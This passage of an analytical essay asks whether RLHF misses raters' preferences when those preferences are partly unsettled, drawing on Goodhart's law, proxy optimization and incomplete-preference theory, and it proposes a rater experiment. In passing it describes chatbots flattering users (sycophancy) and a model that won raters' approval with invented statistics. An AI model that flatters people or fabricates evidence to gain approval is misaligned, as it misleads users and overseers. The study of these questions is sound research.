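Every rater reconsiders every pair, scores the answers again, and says whether their first choice was right, a close call or a mistake. The group that sees nothing new shows how often raters change their verdicts just from reconsidering. Picking the argument at random shows whether raters move towards one particular answer or towards whichever answer they have just read an argument for.

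A month later, all participants judge new pairs with the same trade-offs, so they can't repeat a verdict they remember. They get no help with the sycophancy and length pairs. For the accuracy pairs, everyone sees notes on the errors, because still wanting correct answers wouldn't help anyone spot a new mistake.

The main analysis combines each person's weights from before the experiment with their scores from the second look. If these correctly predict the second choice, a change in beliefs is enough to explain why the person switched. If the scores have hardly moved and the choice has, the weights must have changed. The two readings predict different results:

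| Sign | If raters already had the preference | If raters formed it while judging |
|---|---|---|
| First choice called a mistake | Most people who switch say so and name something they hadn't known | Most call it a close call, or call it a mistake whichever way the argument pushed them |
| Agreement between kinds of reflection | The groups with time, notes or a warning move towards the same answer, and one argument persuades far more people than the other | Each group moves towards whatever its material emphasized, and both arguments win converts |
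| Persistence | Those groups still agree a month later | The groups return to their first choices, or stay apart where the second look left them |
| Earlier statements | Predict second choices better than first ones | Predict second choices no better than first ones |

Suppose 60% of people first choose the reply that takes their side. If the prior-preference reading is right, that share might fall to about 35% in each of the groups given time, notes or a warning, and most of the people who switched would be those who had earlier said they wanted objections. If the construction reading is right, the share might fall to 40% among people who read the case for candour and rise to 70% among those who read the case for support, and people's earlier statements would predict neither change. With 200 people in each group, a difference of about 10 points between two groups would be unlikely to arise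 by chance, even if each person judged only one pair. Comparing the two arguments would take more pairs or more people, because only half the group reads each one.

The accuracy pairs also test whether the method works. Nearly everyone wants a correct date or a working program, so these pairs should show all four signs. If they don't, the notes may be unclear or the questions about trade-offs too crude, and failing to find an earlier preference about length would be weak evidence that raters had none. Researchers could also test whether the method finds preferences that don't exist by adding two interchangeable replies to "Hello". The analysis should find no long-standing preference between them.

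## Whether a partly unsettled preference can be missed

The experiment might well show that most people have settled only part of what they want and have not decided, for example, how much extra reading one more useful point is worth. If training leads a model to give these people longer answers than they would have chosen on another day, it is hard to say whether they have lost anything they wanted.

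RLHF can miss a preference that is only partly settled. A person with no fixed opinion about length can still object to an answer that repeats itself for three pages. A strict view, on which RLHF can't miss a preference that doesn't exist, would wrongly excuse failures like this one.

### Goodhart's law without true values

The usual statement of Goodhart's law compares a proxy with the thing it stands for. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five Alignment Forum posts, Charlie Steiner calls that thing "True Values" and argues that humans have no True Values. To say what somebody values, an observer has to build a simplified model of them, deciding which situations to look at, what to do when the person contradicts themselves, and how to extend their choices to cases they have never faced. Two observers could agree on every recorded fact about a reluctant heroin addict's behaviour and still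 disagree about whether the addict wants the drug.

Steiner grants that in easy cases it works well to talk about what people want. Trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they removed from their pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. We predict the trainers' behaviour far better if we suppose they wanted a clean pool rather than one full of scraps. Steiner calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to someone helps predict what they do across many situations without complicating the account too much. A preference that changes with the wording of the question does badly on this test, even if the person states it sincerely.

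When the evidence overwhelmingly favours one attribution, as with the trainers, we can safely call the outcome a failure. But people also have competent preferences that conflict, such as wanting bacon and wanting to stay slim, and Steiner concedes that any outcome will go against some of them. The posts therefore compare interpretations of what people want with each other, rather than comparing outcomes with people's true values. A system that pushes hard to make the world extremely good on one interpretation will often make it bad on others.

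In one of Steiner's examples, ten models of your taste in food score a possible meal. Nine give it 2 out of 10 and the tenth gives it 1,000. The average is about 102, so a system that averaged the models would serve the meal. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models, arguing that there is no single true model of your taste, so the tenth could not turn out to be it.

What a rater wants can be interpreted as what they approve of while rating, what they asked for in their request, or what they would approve of if they knew the facts. An answer optimized for the first can do very badly on the other two. Length bias, sycophancy and persuasive errors can all be described this way without deciding what raters really prefer.

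One commenter replied that the argument from Goodhart's law never needed true values to exist. The argument tries to show that a certain way of building AI will fail, so it is stronger if it works even when we grant that people have fixed, consistent values. Optimizing a proxy for those values could still go wrong, as it did when Gao and colleagues optimized against an imitation of a fixed gold model. If people have no such values, the commenter concluded, the difficulty remains and may get worse.

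The reply works as a defence of the warning, because a developer can't escape Goodhart's law by pointing out that raters are inconsistent. But assuming for the sake of argument that raters have true values doesn't justify the claim that a particular long answer missed a particular rater's values. Steiner answered that the big question is how to talk about misalignment without a unique standard.

Giving up the assumption that people have true values also need not make the problem worse. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner describes the aim as landing somewhere in a "fuzzy blob of values" that observers could reasonably attribute to us. That is easier than matching one exact set of values, because if several answers are acceptable, fewer count as failures.

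### What is wrong with following a proxy

A university department that can't easily measure good research may count publications instead. The count is only a proxy, but that alone is no reason to avoid using it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximizing a proxy makes things worse. Neth starts from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) introduced in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

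In the model, true value depends on several features of the world and the proxy on only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. Maximizing the proxy therefore drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above that level, one could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy's value.

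Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty can't exceed 20. The best achievable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the starting point is 2 of each.

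Neth's condition for harm, called Actual Balance, holds when some feature that the proxy omits is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a different condition, which Neth finds both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold where following the proxy does no harm, as in the example that starts from 2 of each. It also excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, which makes it too strong, since proxies can clearly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

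These results describe the endpoint of optimization but don't predict when the damage starts. According to Neth, using a proxy may be fine as long as one doesn't optimize it too hard. For example, a reward for detail that ignores brevity might improve curt answers for a while before making them tedious.

Neth writes for most of the paper as if there were one true measure of value, but then points out that Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, and that this ordering can leave some pairs unranked. A person who has never decided how much brevity to give up for more detail may still be sure that an extremely long answer is worse than the one they used to get.

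### A range of weights instead of one

Economists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The standard theory of rational choice assumes completeness, but its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, thought it "very dubious" that the assumption was even a suitable idealization (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Robert Aumann, who developed a version of the theory without completeness in 1962, found the assumption hard to accept even as a rule for how people ought to choose.

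A gap in someone's preferences differs from indifference. Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) illustrates the difference with Jean-Paul Sartre's story about a student of his who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the student were indifferent, a slight improvement to either option should decide the matter. But he would probably still be unable to choose if he learned that he would be a little more useful as a soldier than he had thought.

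Wang follows the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who call two options incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either. They compare the undecided person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. One of Steiner's readers similarly suggested that a person has many preferences that sometimes conflict, and Steiner accepted the rewording.

The mathematical version replaces a single utility function with a set of them, called a multi-representation. As McCarthy and colleagues define it:

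x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) represents an incomplete preference as a set of functions, each of which ranks every pair of options. The person prefers x to y when every function ranks x higher, and has no preference between them when some functions rank x higher and others rank y higher. McCarthy and colleagues found that some incomplete preferences satisfy the usual conditions of consistency and continuity but can't be represented this way by functions that weight outcomes by their probability. Their counterexamples require uncountably many dimensions, so they don't apply when answers differ in only a few qualities.

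A weighting is admissible if the person's settled preferences don't rule it out. Training has determinately missed a partly unsettled preference if some other available answer ranks above the optimized answer on every admissible weighting.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each answer is scored as w × detail + (1 − w) × brevity, and a person's preferences allow any w from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Answer | Detail | Brevity | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
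|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Long | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Padded | 8 | 1 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

The ranking of the short and long answers reverses at w = 0.5, so a model that writes either one instead of the other has not determinately missed the person's preference. This is a gap in the preference rather than indifference. If the person were indifferent, raising the short answer's brevity from 8 to 8.5 would make it the preferred answer, but it only moves the crossing point to about 0.53. The long answer, however, beats the padded one at every admissible weight, so a model that writes the padded answer when it could have written the long one has missed the preference, even though the person never settled on a value of w.

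Whether an answer counts as a determinate miss under this definition depends on what else the model could have written. The padded answer beats the short one at weights above about 0.64, so if those were the only two options, choosing the padded one would not be a determinate miss. A rater who sees only that pair might reasonably pick the padded one.

The padded answer offers the same detail as the long one and takes longer to read, so anyone who gives brevity any weight should reject it. The limits on w matter more for an exhaustive answer that scores 9 for detail and 1 for brevity. It beats the long answer on detail but comes out ahead overall only if w is above 0.75, so for a person whose weights stop at 0.7, it too is a determinate miss. Wang makes a related point about methods that only discard options worse in some respect and better in none. Such a method can't make the easy choice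 between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because each option offers something the other lacks.

Suppose the model writes a middling answer that scores 5.5 for both qualities, and so 5.5 overall at any weight. It is never the best answer, because at every weight either the short answer or the long one scores at least 6. But no single answer beats it at every weight, and its worst score, 5.5, is better than either rival's worst score, 5.2. Someone who doesn't know what they will want when they read it could sensibly choose it, much as Steiner trusts the pessimistic models about the meal. This is a reason to call an answer a miss only if a single alternative beats it at every weight, rather than whenever it is never the best.

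We can apply the same range of weights to Neth's example, with w now the weight on happiness. The state with 3 of each scores 3 at any weight. The state with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty scores between 1.3 and 2.97, so moving to it from 3 of each is a determinate loss. Moving to it from 2 of each is a gain if w is above about 0.47 and a loss if w is below that, and the person's preferences don't settle which.

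### How comparison data hide the gap

Ordinary RLHF can't model a preference with gaps, because for any two reward scores, either one is higher or they are equal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that a single reward scale can't represent preferences that are incomplete because they are based on incommensurable values.

Rating tasks often hide gaps in a rater's preferences by requiring a choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that when someone has to choose between options they can't compare, a system learning from their choices will model them as irrational. They may pick at random and reverse the choice when they see the same pair again. The system treats the reversal as error, although the rater has made no mistake.

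Letting raters answer "I can't compare these" might help, but Wang doubts that many people could reliably distinguish being unable to compare two options from being unsure or indifferent. Raters' choices alone won't show which of these is the case either.

Reducing a partly unsettled preference to a single number affects what the model writes. If the weight fitted to the data is w = 0.55, the long answer scores 0.4 above the short one. A model trained with those scores as rewards, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and the two answers equally likely at the start, will write the long answer about 98% of the time. For a person who accepts any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, no single answer it writes is a determinate miss. But for a user who accepts only weights from 0.3 to 0.45, the short answer is better at every one of those weights, and the model will almost never write it.

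Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights and letting the system act on a preference only where all the models agree. Where they disagree, a chatbot could ask how much detail the user wants. Wang has not tested this idea. Neth notes that machine learning researchers already use sets of proxies, and that a set can still omit something nobody has measured.

### Complaints that need no earlier preference

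Preferences are only one standard a developer might use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) repeats a list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that distinguishes people's instructions, their intentions, what they choose, what they would choose if informed, their well-being and their values. Some complaints about optimized answers therefore seem not to depend on an earlier preference between the answers, though several of them do.

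Whether a false statement counts against an answer depends on what the user wanted the answer for. A wrong appeal date is wrong whatever the user wanted, and it counts against an answer when the user asked to be informed. But a novelist who asks for a swindler's sales pitch will not complain that it is untrue. The purpose of a request is usually plain from the request itself.

How accurate an answer needs to be also depends on its purpose. "About a month" may be accurate enough for someone planning their summer, but not for someone about to file an appeal. A false answer can be a fault even if the user is happy with it. If the user passes the wrong date to a neighbour who never asked the chatbot anything, the neighbour may lose an appeal.

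When an answer breaks an instruction, the person who gave it can object even if they had no settled view behind it, because the complaint rests on what they said. Someone who asks for at most 300 words and gets 450 can object even if they chose 300 because it was a round number. Similarly, a diner who picks soup at random and gets salad has the wrong order.

The user's preference matters again when the instruction is vague or the user changes their mind. "Keep it short" sets no number, so working out what the user meant involves considering a range of lengths they might accept. A user who reads the 450 words and is happy with them can also waive the limit and withdraw the complaint, since the complaint depends on their authority over the task.

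Some researchers think models should follow the norms of a role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than anyone's preferences. Wang objects that these norms can be incommensurable too. A good adviser should be both candid and tactful, but the role's norms don't determine how much candour to give up for tact when advising someone who has shouted at a clerk. A reply that is less candid than another and no more tactful may still be wrong by those norms, as with the padded answer.

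If we say that an answer won approval in a way the person would reject, we are explicitly appealing to a preference about how they are persuaded. They may have formed that preference only when somebody described the method to them, so we need the same evidence for it as for any other claim about what they wanted all along.

For some routes, we can restate the complaint without that appeal. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted an argument partly because it contained statistics that the model had invented. The developer had collected their approval as evidence that the argument was sound, and the invented statistics made it poor evidence. This holds even if the raters wouldn't mind having been fooled. It does require a standard of soundness other than approval, which in the reading task was the answer key.

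No such restatement exists for a user who knows that a chatbot would praise anyone, enjoys the praise anyway, and comes to value it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for when people let a simplified measure replace their own richer values. The forum post *value capture* describes one objection to this, that people stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience and instead buy them "off the rack". A person who has talked to the same effusive chatbot for months may have done something similar.

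If that person approves of both their new taste and how they acquired it, a critic can no longer say that the chatbot went against their preferences. The critic has to claim that people are better off working out their own values, whether or not they want to. That claim about well-being may be true, but it needs its own defence, and someone who prefers to let others guide them could dispute it.

### Who sets the range

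If researchers found the limits of 0.3 and 0.7 by asking the person to reflect, they relied on the kind of judgment that may create a preference instead of revealing one. Steiner faces the same difficulty, because which interpretations of a person are reasonable depends partly on how that person wants to be interpreted, and somebody has to infer that too. *Goodhart: Endgame* acknowledges that this is self-referential and accepts it, adding that wanting an AI to reason about us in a particular way needs no deep justification.

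The circularity is less of a problem here than for a claim about a single preference, because a critic doesn't need the exact limits of the range. If the long answer beats the padded one at every weight from 0.1 to 0.9, it also does so across any narrower range within those limits. Any range that includes every weight the person might accept is therefore enough to establish a determinate miss. A critic who wants to persuade others should start with a wide range, because one that is too narrow produces false misses, even though one that is too wide hides some real ones.

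Showing that there was no determinate miss takes different evidence, namely at least one admissible weight that favours the long answer over the short one. A person's choices under several fair wordings of the question could provide this evidence without any reflection on general principles.

A critic can't admit every weight that somebody could be brought to hold. With enough pressure or trickery, people might act on almost any weighting, and then hardly anything would count as a miss. Excluding weights that come from deception or exhaustion requires a view about which influences on a person are legitimate, which is close to what defenders and critics of purified preferences disagree about. Excluding some weights is still a less demanding judgment than picking the right one. When a verdict depends on which weights are excluded, researchers can report how much. The exhaustive answer stops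 being a determinate miss once the person can accept a weight on detail above 0.75, while the padded answer remains one unless the person can give brevity no weight.

The list of qualities is harder to defend than the limits on the weights. Only detail and brevity counted in the illustration, which is partly why the padded answer lost. Suppose the padded answer's extra sentences reassure a worried reader, so it scores 6 for reassurance and the long answer scores 2. If reassurance gets a fifth of the total weight and the rest is divided between detail and brevity as before, with w at 0.7, the padded answer scores 5.92 and the long one 5.84. Widening the range of w would not have revealed this reversal, because reassurance wasn't on the list. If the person has never considered whether they want reassurance in an answer about tax, it is an open question whether the padded answer missed anything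 they wanted.
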